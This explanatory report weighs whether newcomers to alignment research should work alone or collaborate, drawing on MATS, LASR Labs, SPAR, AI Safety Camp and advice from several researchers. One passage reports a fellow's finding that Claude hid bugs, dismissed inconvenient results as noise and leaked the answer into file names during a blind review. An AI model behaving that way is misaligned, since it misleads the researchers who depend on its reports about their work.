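# Should newcomers to alignment research collaborate or work alone?

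## How training programs organise newcomers' research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably act as intended and to detect when they do not. A newcomer here is anyone who has not yet completed a research project in the field, whatever they have done elsewhere. Many newcomers do their first project in a training program, which supplies a supervisor, a deadline and often a stipend. One such program, LASR Labs in London, has taken current undergraduates, engineers with a decade at Google, and chemists and physicists with doctorates who had never worked on AI safety.

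Several people who supervise newcomers advise them to work with collaborators. These supervisors include Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, and Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what happens inside trained AI models. This advice is easy to confuse with the advice to find a mentor, but training programs differ much more in how they handle collaboration than in how they handle mentorship.

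A first project tends to go through the same stages whatever the topic. The newcomer picks a question, such as whether a language model behaves better when it suspects someone is testing it. They write code that puts the model in suitable situations, run the experiments, work out what the results mean and what else could explain them, and write up the work. They repeat stages when an odd result leads them back to the code or to a different question.

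Most research time goes to coding and running experiments. Choosing the question, designing a clean experiment and deciding when to give up take far less time, and they depend on what researchers in the field call research taste. Nanda thinks taste takes a long time to acquire, because feedback on these decisions is poor, but very little time to use. He describes his main role as lending his taste to the people he supervises while they develop their own.

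### Four arrangements

A mentor is an experienced researcher who guides a project, typically in a weekly meeting, but doesn't do most of the daily work. A peer collaborator has a similar level of experience to the newcomer and shares the daily work. A newcomer can have a mentor, a peer collaborator, both, or neither.

A newcomer with both a mentor and a peer collaborator splits the coding and experiments with the peer, and the two bring their results to the mentor each week. A newcomer with only a mentor does all the daily work, but the mentor can catch a bad plan within a week or so. Two newcomers without a mentor can check each other's code and argue over the results, though neither has seen many projects succeed or fail. A newcomer with neither has only their own judgement until strangers read the finished write-up. "Working alone" means having no peer collaborator on the project, so it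 covers both a fellow who sees a senior researcher every week and a person at home with no one to ask.

Newcomers who share an office still have their own projects. They may answer each other's questions or suggest fixes, but they are not responsible for each other's work.

### MATS and its streams

MATS is a full-time research fellowship that connects newcomers to alignment, security and governance research with mentors. Its Summer 2026 program, from June to August, was planned to be its largest so far, with 120 participants, called fellows, and 100 mentors. The main program lasts 10 to 12 weeks, depending on the cohort, at 40 hours a week. Each fellow belongs to a stream, a group led by one or more mentors around a shared research agenda, and can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. Besides mentors and peers, fellows get help from research managers employed by MATS, who meet most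 fellows weekly, follow their progress and help when a project stalls.

After the summer, fellows can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS (2026) estimates in a guide for applicants that about 75% of fellows continue, and that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program.

MATS tells applicants that each fellow will work on an independent research project with guidance from mentors and may collaborate with other fellows, depending on the stream. According to the guide, "most fellows" work on independent projects. "Independent" probably means that the fellow drives the project, since MATS uses the word for the whole program, including streams that put several fellows on one project. Still, a reader of both texts would assume that fellows by default work with a mentor and no peer collaborator, within a cohort that shares offices, meals and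 housing. Three streams show how far practice departs from that default.

**Nanda's stream** has participants work in pairs from early on. For the cohort whose research phase ran from January to March 2026, he planned a five-week online exploration phase for about 32 people, chosen by an individual application task. The first three weeks were part-time preparation: reading, talks, and projects of a few days with other participants. The last two weeks were a full-time research sprint (a short project with a fixed end) in pairs. About 8 people, chosen largely for their sprint work, would then spend 12 weeks in person in Berkeley. There they again worked in pairs, and each pair wrote a paper, with a weekly 90-minute check-in with Nanda and some help by message in between.

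Participants work in pairs in both phases, but the pairs get different amounts of mentoring. During exploration, Nanda alone is responsible for more than thirty participants, and he warns them that the phase is unstructured and that they will mostly rely on one another. A sprint pair is therefore close to two newcomers working without a mentor, while a pair in the research phase has a mentor's regular attention. The sprint is also a selection test, so a newcomer's place in the research phase depends heavily on work done jointly with one other person, and it must sometimes be hard to tell who did what.

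*Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025), a notice by a member of MATS's operations staff, announced the following round. That round has the same two phases and the same numbers, about 32 people and then about 8, and its research phase runs from June 1 to August 21, 2026. Ha does not mention pairs, so the detail about pairing comes from the earlier cohort.

The "megastream" is a coalition of mentors, including Perez, who share one application and often supervise projects together. The summer 2026 programme was to open with a pitch session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the nonprofit Redwood Research and other organisations would propose projects. Fellows would have about a week to try projects and look for early signs of failure before submitting their preferences, and assignments would follow from week 2. Whoever pitched a project would be its primary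 mentor, with the main say on its milestones, and other supervisors could join as co-mentors.

Fellows in this stream meet weekly with their mentors and collaborators, and on some projects the fellows also meet briefly every day without the mentors. MATS gives no standard number of fellows per project for this stream. Fellows get collaborators by choosing a project rather than by looking for a partner, and the trial week lets them see some of the work before they commit to it.

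**The Alignment Research Center** (ARC), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave, is closer to solitary work. Its fellows work in its offices and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, sometimes two to three. Beyond that, a typical fellow is likely to spend about 25% of their time actively collaborating or learning about others' research. This is an upper limit on collaboration because it includes time spent learning what others are doing, and the other researchers may be ARC staff, whom this report doesn't count as peers. Most fellows also take on several projects, and some have more than one mentor.

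Other mentors state a preference but don't build a program around it. Conmy writes "I think collaborations are strong" in MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, the page for his stream on testing interpretability methods. He says he would try to pair a new fellow with someone, most likely another newcomer but possibly one of his fellows in the extension phase. An extension fellow would have several months' head start, so the newcomer would get some mentoring along with the shared work.

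These arrangements continued in the next cohort, which ran for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, 2026. MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the page for that cohort, repeats the statement about independent projects and ARC's 25%, and lists the megastream as the "Anthropic Stream", with the same trial week and meetings. A 12-week MATS cohort starts on January 19, 2027, and applications open on December 17 for another that will run from June 1 to August 20. MATS's *Neel Nanda* puts the number of fellows Nanda has worked with at about 60 but gives no dates for another sprint.

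### What pairing does to a mentor's week

A mentor who takes *n* fellows, puts *k* of them on each project and gives each project *h* hours a week needs *nh/k* hours a week for supervision. At Nanda's published figure of 1.5 hours per pair, supervising eight fellows in four pairs takes 6 hours a week. Supervising the same eight on separate projects, at 1.5 hours each, would take 12.

The comparison assumes that solo and shared projects need equally long meetings, which may not be true. But even at one hour each, the minimum MATS tells fellows to expect, meetings for eight solo projects would take 8 hours, compared with 6 hours for four pairs. Nanda could also keep the total at 6 hours by cutting solo meetings to 45 minutes, but each fellow would then have half as long with him. Or he could spend the full 12 hours and supervise sixteen people in pairs instead of eight people working alone.

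Pairing therefore saves scarce supervision time, which is a reason to use it whether or not newcomers learn more or do better research in pairs. This is an inference from the supervision hours and does not establish why Nanda uses pairs. It does affect how to read mentors' advice, because a mentor could be right to prefer pairs even if each member progressed no faster than they would have alone. The hours saved can go to somebody who would otherwise have had no mentor, but they benefit a newcomer only if the newcomer is that extra person.

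The pressure on mentors to save time by pairing fellows also varies widely. Across MATS in Summer 2026, there were 1.2 fellows per mentor. A mentor with one fellow has nobody to pair them with inside the stream, and a mentor with two saves perhaps an hour a week by pairing them. The case for pairing is stronger for mentors like Nanda, who has eight fellows at once, but even they can save time by discussing several separate projects in one group meeting. The scheduled weekly hour in Conmy's stream is a group meeting. Fellows get less time on their own problem this way, but nobody has to share a project.

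### Programs that work in teams

Outside MATS, teams are common, and LASR Labs promotes teamwork as its main attraction. Its next round runs for 13 weeks, from January 11 to April 9, 2027, full time and in person. In "week 0", participants study and criticise a few candidate projects and state their preferences, and the organisers then match them into teams of three or four. Each team has an experienced supervisor and spends the remaining 12 weeks producing one paper. LASR Labs contrasts this with programs built around individual mentorship or open-ended exploration, and says it suits people who like group accountability and want the rigour that a full-time team can bring to a question. Although this is advertising, it fairly describes the trade-off, in which participants can give one question more attention as a team but have less choice over what that question is.

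The Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR) is a remote, part-time program that lasts three months. Each mentor proposes a project and picks as many mentees as they feel able to supervise. Mentors give 2 to 10 hours a week, and mentees give 5 to 20. For its Fall 2025 round, SPAR offered more than 80 projects and expected to accept more than 200 mentees, which suggests an average of two or three per project, though a newcomer may still be the only mentee on a project. By Spring 2026, SPAR had grown to more than 130 projects.

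AI Safety Camp, another three-month online program, recruits teams around a project lead. Its proposal template gives the normal team size as three to five people, including the lead, but allows exceptions where the project calls for them. For the round from January to April 2026, the camp required leads of research projects to have some research experience, and a year of a PhD or an earlier program such as MATS was enough. Leads also had to take an active part for at least 10 hours a week. They choose the research question and are responsible for the team, as a mentor might be, but they also share the daily work and may be only a project or two ahead of the others. A newcomer on such a team has peers, but whether they also have a mentor depends on who the lead is.

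AI Safety Camp team members also commit to at least 10 hours a week and may join only one team. The organisers set that limit because people who joined more than one usually ran short of time and dropped out of one of the projects. Unlike people working alone, teams can lose a collaborator halfway through a project, and this risk seems especially high in part-time programs.

The Pivotal Research Fellowship, a nine-week in-person program in London, looks more like the MATS default. Fellows have a research manager and meet one-to-one with an outside mentor every week. The roughly 25 fellows in a cohort work on related but separate projects. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub instead put people in teams of two to four under a mentor, in a part-time program that ran from July to October 2026. Participants spent a week together in person and then worked remotely for 8 to 10 weeks.

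Head counts alone make these programs look more alike than they are, because a team of four may work full time or only in spare evenings. The last column below gives the estimated total hours newcomers put into one project, assuming a 40-hour week for full-time programs and 13 weeks for a three-month one.

| Program | Format | People on a project | Rough hours per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, 12-week cohort | Full time, in person | One by default, two in Nanda's stream | 480 alone, 960 for a pair |
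| LASR Labs | Full time, in person | 3–4 | 1,440–1,920, after week 0 |
| SPAR | Part time, remote | Mentor decides; about 2–3 on average | 130–780 |
| AI Safety Camp | Part time, online | 3–5, including the lead | 390–650 at the minimum commitment |

A LASR Labs team puts three to four times as much labour into its paper as a MATS fellow working alone does in the same season, before any extension. A stronger paper from the team would therefore be little evidence about whether collaboration makes each person more productive. At AI Safety Camp, five people each working 10 hours a week supply 50 hours between them, only a little more than one full-time fellow. A single volunteer working at that rate would have about 130 hours in three months, which is not much for a research project. Part-time programs may need teams to finish a project, but that reason doesn't apply to a newcomer who can work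 on it full time.

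## The case for working with others

Perez and Nanda both recommend working with other people, and both praise mentors more strongly than peers. Neither says that newcomers should never work alone. The two people who do say this are less prominent. One is a researcher with one published paper in the field, and the other helps teach a course for newcomers.

### What Perez and Nanda recommend

Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024, since updated) sets out default norms for most of the projects he supervises outside Anthropic. Each project has its own channel on Slack, a messaging service. After every full day of work, junior collaborators post what they did last, what they plan to do next, and anything blocking or worrying them. Perez encourages the others on the project to read these updates and comment. He also holds a weekly meeting, asks for a one-to-one at least every four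 weeks, and wants people to ask for help quickly and "shamelessly".

Perez adds that someone working full time on a project should "probably" meet with their collaborators at least once more a week, without him, to coordinate and get feedback, though he calls this meeting "not strictly necessary" and leaves it to the collaborators' preferences. He clearly thinks collaborators help, since he lists "not enough collaboration" among the problems people should raise with him. But he is describing how to run a project that already has several people, and he gives no general rule against working alone.

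His reasons for the daily updates are mostly about mentoring, since the updates let him notice between meetings when someone is stuck or wasting time. He also warns that he may take up to a week to answer a message, so a peer who reads the channel every day will often be the first to respond. People with two or more first-author papers are free to work more independently, which suggests he thinks beginners need close contact more than others do. He writes that close mentorship is "maybe the fastest path" to expertise, but makes no comparable claim about peers.

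Hughes and Perez go further in a later post, *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (2025). They say that their projects often have a short daily meeting of close collaborators, which they find "essential" for agreeing on goals, choosing the right work and finishing on time. John Hughes, an independent researcher whom Perez mentored at MATS, wrote most of the post. This advice, too, is for existing teams. For early, cheap experiments and one-person projects, they recommend working directly in a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results), which they say is often the most efficient approach.

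In September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to mechanistic interpretability that having "a mentor, or at least collaborators" is incredibly useful. He treats collaborators as the fallback, but thinks they are much easier to find than mentors, and suggests looking in local AI safety groups, at universities and conferences, and in online chat groups. He also recommends getting to know other learners just to swap feedback, which doesn't require a shared project. He considers his field unusually easy to learn alone, so he writes most of his advice for people who don't yet have a mentor.

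### Explicit advice against working alone

*The Leaky AI Safety Pipeline* (2026), by an independent researcher, gives "Do not work alone" as its first guideline. A workshop had just accepted the researcher's first AI security paper, which took eight months of work with one other independent collaborator. The researcher criticises Nanda for underplaying collaboration, and reports that a friend summarised Nanda's approach as doing short sprint projects alone. The researcher estimates that explaining one's thinking to an invested collaborator provides about 80% of the calibration a mentor normally would.

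That figure is a guess from one person's experience, and the researcher had no mentored project in the field to compare it with. The same post also gives a good deal of support to mentoring. The researcher got strategic guidance from people in other fields, regrets not emailing the authors whose work the paper built on, and values peer review as "basically free mentorship". They also say newcomers need someone knowledgeable to correct their thinking, so the missing 20% apparently matters.

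A facilitator of BlueDot's technical AI safety course gives narrower advice, that newcomers should apply to SPAR or a similar part-time program rather than try to write and publish a first paper alone. The facilitator doesn't object to working alone on course material, paper replications, or projects of up to two weeks. They have some stake in this, because BlueDot runs one of the short projects they recommend, but their main recommendation is SPAR.

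Part of the facilitator's case is about choosing a problem. A newcomer alone may pick a question that is too hard or that nobody cares about, whereas a senior scientist can point to a suitable one. This is an argument for having a mentor, while the argument about feedback speed applies to peers as well. Someone working alone may hear nothing until a friend reads the draft or a reviewer rejects it, but a member of a fellowship team talks to a mentor every week and to teammates every day. Any of them might save weeks of effort by recognising an idea that somebody has already tried or that can't work, though a fellow beginner is less likely to do so.

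The facilitator also observes that most papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had four or more authors, and that papers with one or two were very rare. But an author list doesn't show who shared the daily work. A doctoral student who ran every experiment and listed three advisers as coauthors would have a four-author paper, despite working alone in the sense used here. Accepted papers also don't show how often solo projects fail.

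More usefully, the facilitator compares a mentored team with a mentored newcomer who has no peers. They think joining a fellowship is, on average, better than writing to a senior scientist and doing a project under that scientist's supervision. The newcomer would get one to three hours of attention a week but still do most of the work. They would also lack a clear deadline and teammates to supply missing skills or create a sense of obligation. Deadlines don't depend on having teammates, though. MATS traditionally has its fellows submit a research plan midway through the program and present their work at a symposium at the end, whether or not they share a project.

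### The workload estimate in hours

The facilitator estimates that a typical NeurIPS paper with four authors takes about four months, with one senior author contributing 2 to 5 hours a week and the other three contributing 15 to 20 hours each. The facilitator also estimates that a single author would need about six months full time to do the same work, while a member of a fellowship team would spend about 15 hours a week for three to five months. The conversion below assumes a 40-hour full-time week.

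| Who does the work | Approximate hours |
|---|---|
| Three junior authors together, over four months | 780–1,040 |
| The senior author, over the same four months | 35–90 |
| One person alone, full time for six months | 1,040 |
| One member of a fellowship team | 195–325 |

A newcomer working alone would therefore put in three to five times as many hours as a newcomer on a team. For a published paper, the fairer comparison is 325 hours, because the facilitator's lower figure is for less successful projects. Three teammates at 325 hours each would spend 975 hours in total, almost as much as the solo author. On these numbers, each member saves time because the team divides the work, with little sign that the total hours fall.

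The comparison also assumes that someone working alone would attempt a project of the same size. A sensible newcomer with 325 hours would pick a smaller question, and might learn more by handling every stage of it. The facilitator doesn't account for the time teammates spend coordinating, or for how hard it is to get in. They give SPAR's acceptance rate as 20% for people who apply to three to five projects.

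Collaborators have to share the credit for a paper, but they may not lose much by it. MATS's *Anthropic*, the page for Perez's stream, describes the usual outcome of a project as a first-author or co-first-author paper. A newcomer who needs a paper to show future employers could reasonably prefer doing a third of the work on a joint paper to doing all of it alone. The time saved is a weaker reason to collaborate for a newcomer who mainly wants to learn, because some of it would have been practice.

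### Motivation

On a team, a newcomer says at each weekly call what they will finish by the next, and the others plan their own work around that. If the experiment fails, the newcomer still reports it, and the team decides together what to try next. If they get stuck between calls, a teammate can help. The facilitator thinks people working alone are more likely to become discouraged at this point and abandon the project, because they have only their own determination to keep them going.

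A fellow beginner can provide most of the accountability that a mentor does, since it takes no research experience to expect a result by an agreed day and be disappointed when it doesn't arrive. Nanda says that mentors provide accountability, but that even a very hands-off person can do so if the newcomer has to present work to them. A mentor also brings the hope of a good reference or a job, and the stress of trying to impress someone. A peer depends on the newcomer's work from day to day, so they will probably notice sooner when it stops.

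It is less clear that the peer has to be on the same project. Hughes and Perez use a Slack channel for daily updates across a whole cohort, and say that this helps people keep themselves accountable. Two newcomers with separate projects could do the same for each other in a ten-minute call. They couldn't share a failure as easily, though. When an experiment fails after a week's work, a collaborator has lost the week too and has the same reason to find out why it failed, whereas a friend on another project can only sympathise and make suggestions.

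The independent researcher who advises against working alone has about a dozen friends who took a BlueDot course. Very few of them went on to publish peer-reviewed technical work in AI safety, and those who gave up on research blamed a lack of mentorship and guidance. The researcher thinks matching newcomers with collaborators would relieve much of this shortage. It might, but the friends said they lacked someone to guide them, and a peer who is just as lost may not keep them going for long.

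### Catching mistakes

A second person can question the code, the data and the interpretation of a result. Code is the most straightforward to check. Another person reads each change before it becomes part of the project. Hughes and Perez report that such reviews have found many bugs in their projects, and that a single bug can mean repeating days or weeks of experiments. A beginner with a software background can review code as well as many mentors can, and is more likely to have the time.

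But Hughes and Perez recommend careful review mainly for longer projects with expensive experiments. They advise against overdoing it early on, when researchers are quickly testing whether an idea has promise. Perez spends about 75% of his time in this early mode. Nanda commented under their post that mechanistic interpretability projects often stay in this mode almost throughout. Code review may therefore matter less in his field, even though he has his fellows work in pairs.

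During this early phase, a collaborator can help more by asking questions. The newcomer explains what they did and what they think it means, and the listener asks about whatever doesn't follow. In pair programming, one person types while the other thinks ahead and asks questions, and they regularly swap roles. Harrington, in *Pair Programming as Peer Mentorship* (2026), a talk promoting the practice among researchers who code, argues that the less experienced partner is useful because their questions expose hidden assumptions. Harrington runs such sessions and offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible, since someone who doesn't know why a step is there has to ask.

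How much a partner adds depends on whether they would make the same mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project contains 100 mistakes and its author catches 60 of them. A partner who catches half of the remaining 40 brings the total to 80. Now suppose that the partner shares the author's blind spot on half of those 40. They can catch only mistakes among the other 20, and if they again catch half, the total is 70. In general, the proportion caught is

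*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *s*)*p*

where *a* is the proportion the author catches, *s* is the share of the remaining mistakes that lie in a common blind spot, and *p* is the proportion of the others that the partner catches. In the second case 30 mistakes survive, and 20 of them are mistakes that neither person would recognise however long they discussed the project.

A mentor shares fewer of a beginner's blind spots but sees less of the work. To continue the invented example, suppose a mentor shares none, sees enough detail to judge only half of the 40 remaining mistakes, and catches 80% of those. Those 16 bring the total caught to 76, which is more than with the partner who shares the beginner's blind spots and fewer than with the partner who doesn't. So a newcomer looking for a peer to catch mistakes has reason to prefer someone with a different background.

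*MATS 9 Retrospective and Advice* (2026), by Kane, a fellow who worked with a teammate and two mentors, gives examples of mistakes that a peer may miss. Kane writes that weekly meetings with the mentors sometimes revealed that a full day had been spent on something "doomed from the start". Presumably the teammate hadn't seen the problem either. Kane also avoided two dead ends after learning in casual conversation at dinner that other people were already pursuing the same ideas. That information came from other fellows in the cohort, so a newcomer with a solo project could have learned it the same way.

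Kane relied heavily on language models, an obvious substitute for a human partner, but found that Claude, Anthropic's model, hid bugs and dismissed inconvenient results as noise. When Kane asked for a blind review of a dataset, Claude often put the behaviour that the reviewer was supposed to guess in the file name. A fellow beginner could have caught that. Kane also ran four substantial experiments at once with Claude's help, and all of them had critical logical flaws because Kane couldn't follow them closely enough. These were models from early 2026, and later ones may be more careful. But writing code faster with a model also gives a newcomer more results to check, which makes a second person more useful.

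### Passing on skills

Researchers have many habits they never think to explain, such as looking at the raw data before plotting it, or testing a script on ten examples before running it on ten thousand. A newcomer can pick these up by watching someone work, asking about what they see, and trying it on their own problem with the other person there to correct them. Perez recommends pairing to learn keyboard shortcuts and similar tricks, and Nanda recommends pair programming with more experienced programmers to absorb deeper engineering skills.

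Peers can teach each other much of this, because newcomers to alignment research are often experienced in another field. A software engineer can show a physicist how to organise a codebase, and the physicist can show the engineer how to tell a real effect from noise. Two recent graduates of the same course have less to teach each other. Harrington similarly says that researchers from different disciplines use different tools and can show each other something new.

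Research taste is much harder to learn from a peer. Nanda suggests that newcomers write down questions before a meeting with their mentor, predict the answers, and then ask about any that surprise them. A newcomer who did this with another beginner would learn to predict answers that may be no better than their own. When there is no mentor, Nanda suggests asking collaborators to rate research ideas, and comparing the ratings could at least show a newcomer which ideas need a better defence. But he warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they learn to doubt bad ones, so two enthusiastic beginners could easily talk each other into spending a month on a bad idea.

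The skills that peers teach best are also the easiest to learn alone. Nanda sorts research skills by how quickly feedback arrives. Feedback takes minutes or hours for writing and debugging an experiment, weeks for deciding when to give up on a direction, and months for coming up with good ideas. A newcomer working alone still sees immediately when their code crashes.

Even so, the quicker skills matter a great deal in a first project. Perez gives about 70% of the weight in his description of a strong collaborator to getting ideas to work quickly, and 20% to driving the project's direction. For beginners he shifts the weight further towards execution, since he often sets the direction himself. A newcomer with a mentor like that can rely on the mentor's taste during the project and learn much of the rest from a capable peer. Without a mentor, a pair has to choose its own problem, and running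 experiments quickly won't help much if the problem is poor.

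## The case for starting alone

A newcomer can start a small project alone this afternoon, but finding a suitable partner may take weeks. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that a lack of collaborators was one of the obstacles to an alignment career that shrank most for fellows during the program, along with a lack of mentorship. This suggests that partners are probably scarce for people outside such programs.

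### Projects too small to share

Nanda gives newcomers to mechanistic interpretability a plan they can follow alone. He thinks the field suits this because tutorials are plentiful, experiments need only modest computing power, and results come quickly. Newcomers spend at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects lasting one to five days each.

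A typical project starts from a published finding, for instance that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. The newcomer reproduces the result and then tries the method on another model. They don't need an original idea or a write-up, but Nanda wants them to spend at least an hour afterwards working out what went wrong. If they learn nothing in two hours, they should change their approach, and after two or three dead ends they can drop the problem.

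Working with a partner is awkward on a project this small. The project may be over before the two people find a time to meet, and a newcomer who wants to abandon it would first have to persuade the partner. Practising alone may also make a newcomer easier to mentor later. Conmy writes on his MATS page that he finds it somewhat easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch.

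The case for starting alone still leaves room for peers, and participants in Nanda's program do some of their short projects together. The argument from access also weakens as projects grow. After the throwaway projects, Nanda moves newcomers on to sprints of one or two weeks, the best of which can turn into work lasting months. A week spent looking for a partner is longer than any throwaway project but only a small part of a three-month one.

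### Showing who did what

A solo project makes it clear who did the work. Nanda relied on this in his August 2025 call for applicants, when he asked each person to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two more hours for a summary. He wanted to find the most promising people rather than those with the best credentials. He considers the task a fairly realistic simulation of research, though he admits his assessments are still very noisy. Five of the eight fellows in one of his earlier cohorts had little previous experience in the field.

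The solo stage, which Nanda uses to select people, is short, however. Applicants spend at most 22 hours on the task, not counting any earlier study. Those who complete the program then spend about 80 hours in a paired sprint and 480 in a paired research phase, assuming 40-hour weeks, so the solo task takes up less than 4% of the 582 hours.

That order makes sense because the first solo project shows more about a newcomer than the fifth does. It shows whether they can choose a manageable question, run the experiments and explain the results honestly, which prospective partners want to know as much as mentors do. Further solo projects can show improvement, but they can't show whether the newcomer can work in someone else's code or give up a favourite idea when a colleague finds a flaw in it.

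Joint papers don't seem to have held Nanda's fellows back, either. Nearly all his recent fellows had published as co-first authors, and by August 2025 seven former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies. He is highly selective, so many might have done well anyway, but employers evidently didn't insist on solo work.

MATS as a whole also tests applicants individually before placing them. According to MATS, applicants to the empirical track for the Winter 2027 cohort take one or two assessments of research taste and technical skill, and those who advance then choose streams.

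Solo tests can still be poor evidence of how someone will do. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of applications to MATS, compares applicants' scores on a standard coding test with later ratings from their mentors. Across three cohorts, the scores predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with the ratings. This is partly to be expected, since mentors rate only admitted applicants, most of whom presumably scored well. The result also tells us little about Nanda's task, which is far closer to research than a coding test is. But the analysis recommends that reviewers keep considering publication records, which it describes as the most consistent signal across cohorts, and a newcomer can earn a publication on a team.

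### Independent judgement

The most ambitious argument for starting alone is that alignment needs people who haven't absorbed everyone else's assumptions. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, makes this argument in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021), a guide for people who want to set their own research agenda. He argues that researchers don't yet know how to frame the problem, let alone solve it, so the field needs people who aren't committed to the strategies of senior researchers and existing organisations. He advises newcomers to draw on knowledge that others in the field lack, as he did with economics and systems biology.

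Wentworth uses "independent" to mean self-employed and, usually, not following anyone else's agenda. He tells his readers to post their reasoning publicly, comment on other people's work, and ask experienced researchers directly for feedback, since many ignore posts they don't find promising. He doesn't tell them to avoid collaborators. He wrote the guide mostly for people who already have the technical skills, which he says probably means graduate-level education, so it is a poor fit for a newcomer who is still learning to run an experiment.

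Wentworth's later post, *Most People Start With The Same Few Bad Ideas* (2022), makes a case for peers. He estimates that about 75% of newcomers from machine learning first propose some version of training an AI to help align AI. He thinks most newcomers take around five years to get from their first bad idea to something plausibly useful, and that they get there much faster if they look for holes in their own plans, for example in a group whose members critique each other's. These figures are his impressions, and the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the ideas weren't bad, but were entire research topics rather than solutions. Still, if so many people who start separately propose the same ideas, working alone does little to make them original.

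Radford Neal, commenting on the same post, gave a better argument for solitude. When an experienced researcher explains why a newcomer's idea can't work, the explanation may be wrong, and the field may need someone who notices. Neal thought a newcomer would find it easier to question that explanation in a paper than in conversation with a mentor. Wentworth answered that he gives very little direct feedback on his mentees' ideas, because he doesn't want them to defer to him, and that these exercises work best in a peer group. The worry about deference is a reason to limit a mentor's influence, but it applies much less to a fellow beginner, unless that beginner is unusually sure of themselves.

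Akash and Thomas Larsen (2022), in *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into*, warn against the related mistake of taking up a senior researcher's agenda without understanding how it would help solve alignment as a whole. Newcomers who do this don't develop their own views, and they find the research harder because they don't know what a solution would have to achieve. Akash and Larsen suggest that newcomers try to solve the entire problem, expecting to fail, and study the obstacles that defeat every attempt. They add that newcomers might do this with a few friends, proposing solutions, finding the flaws and fixing them.

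Larsen's own experience suggests that working alone does not stop newcomers from adopting a research agenda uncritically. In a testimonial on MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, he writes that without the program he would have been studying infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty, by himself. He would have chosen it because he liked mathematics, without his own view of which parts of alignment mattered. That is very close to the mistake he and Akash describe, and infra-Bayesianism is one of their two examples of an agenda that newcomers adopt too readily. Larsen credits the mentored program with teaching him to judge for himself, which is notable even though MATS chose the testimonial to attract applicants.

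Nanda would let a beginner work on a problem that someone else chose. The two positions can be combined, since a newcomer can accept a mentor's project and still spend a day alone beforehand, writing down what the project would achieve if it worked and what would make it pointless.

Some newcomers take the call for independent thought too literally. *Part 2 - rant on LW culture about how to do research* is a post about the culture of LessWrong, a forum where much alignment research appears. Its writer, who had just started an alignment program, took the forum's advice to tackle the hardest part first, and its praise for working things out from scratch, to mean they should sit down and think about how to align a superintelligence. They ended up doing nothing, or something only loosely related. They changed their mind after watching alignment researchers build on earlier papers, run experiments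 and make modest improvements.

The writer says the post describes how the advice affected them, not what others meant by it. Their complaint is also more about the size of the task than the lack of company. A newcomer who spends three days alone extending a published result has earlier work to build on and data to learn from, while two friends trying to solve alignment on a whiteboard may have neither.

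### Hobbhahn's advice on independent research

Marius Hobbhahn wrote *Some advice on independent research* (2022) after about a year of independent research alongside his PhD. He describes an apparent paradox: people who can construct a good research agenda can often get hired, while people who can't are unlikely to do good research without supervision. But he thinks independent work makes sense for people who have an agenda that no existing group is pursuing, want a side project while changing fields, can't find a job, or don't want a full-time one.

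Hobbhahn asks people to decide first whether they want to produce a new result or to learn. Many of those he advised realised that they wanted to understand and replicate existing work. He suggests they work through an established curriculum, alone or with others. Jozdien, who commented on Hobbhahn's post, had tried to do something entirely original at the start. Jozdien learned a good deal from the attempt but, having expected to make an original contribution early, became discouraged and took a long time to try again.

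Hobbhahn also describes how independent projects usually go. A funder approves a plausible proposal, the researcher makes some progress, and then an obstacle proves worse than expected. They shrink the project, find it is still too big, and shrink it again. The grant runs out, they publish something unfinished, and they move on feeling dissatisfied. Hobbhahn thinks outcomes vary widely because independent researchers have so little structure and oversight.

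Most of his remedies involve other people. He recommends writing two or three pages on the project's goal, how it could help, and the concrete steps, then showing them to someone more senior before starting. He tells independent researchers to look for collaborators, whether for a short monthly call or for close joint work. He thinks joining a suitable program is "almost surely better" than doing research on one's own. He also suggests committing from the outset to publish a post, even if it reports only that nothing worked. Like Wentworth, he uses "independent" for people without an employer or supervisor, and he doesn't want them to be isolated.

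### What a partner costs

A bad partner can still be worse than none. In *An Unsolicited Guide to Being A Researcher*, a set of slides for students, Eugene Vinitsky of New York University's EMERGE Lab gives one golden rule for collaborators: "Do not block." If one person can't continue until the other finishes something, the second person is making the project worse at that moment. Vinitsky sees reasons to collaborate, since engineering is hard to do alone and many people get bored or lonely. But Vinitsky also insists that research takes deep thought and time alone, so collaborators may set hours when nobody can reach them, provided they tell each other.

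Waiting matters most in short projects. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each handover means half a day of waiting. A three-day project with two handovers then loses a third of its time. A 12-week project with one handover a week loses 6 of its 60 working days, or 10%, and less if the person waiting has other work to do. It is therefore reasonable to do throwaway projects alone, even for someone who intends to collaborate later.

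If one partner works in the evenings and the other only at weekends, a simple question may go unanswered for days. If one codes much faster, they may do nearly everything, and the slower partner gets a publication without much practice. Coordination work, such as keeping shared documents up to date, can also fall unevenly, and Vinitsky finds that attempts to spread it around often fail.

Two newcomers can find many of these problems by doing a short, throwaway project together before they commit to a long one. Fellows in MATS's megastream similarly get a week to try projects before choosing. *Bodydouble / Thinking Assistant matchmaking* gives a small example from a different kind of partnership. The writer tried four assistants, whose main job was to check in every ten minutes over a video call, and found them all helpful, but settled on the one whose hours fitted best.

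If the trial goes well, the partners can add a page to the kind of project plan Hobbhahn recommends. It should state who does what, how many hours each will work, when each piece is due, how they will list the authors, and what happens to the code and the credit if one of them leaves. Authorship is much easier to agree on before anyone knows whose experiment will work. The division of work shouldn't be too clean, though. If one person builds the dataset and the other analyses it, they will seldom delay each other, but neither will check the other's work unless they schedule time for it.

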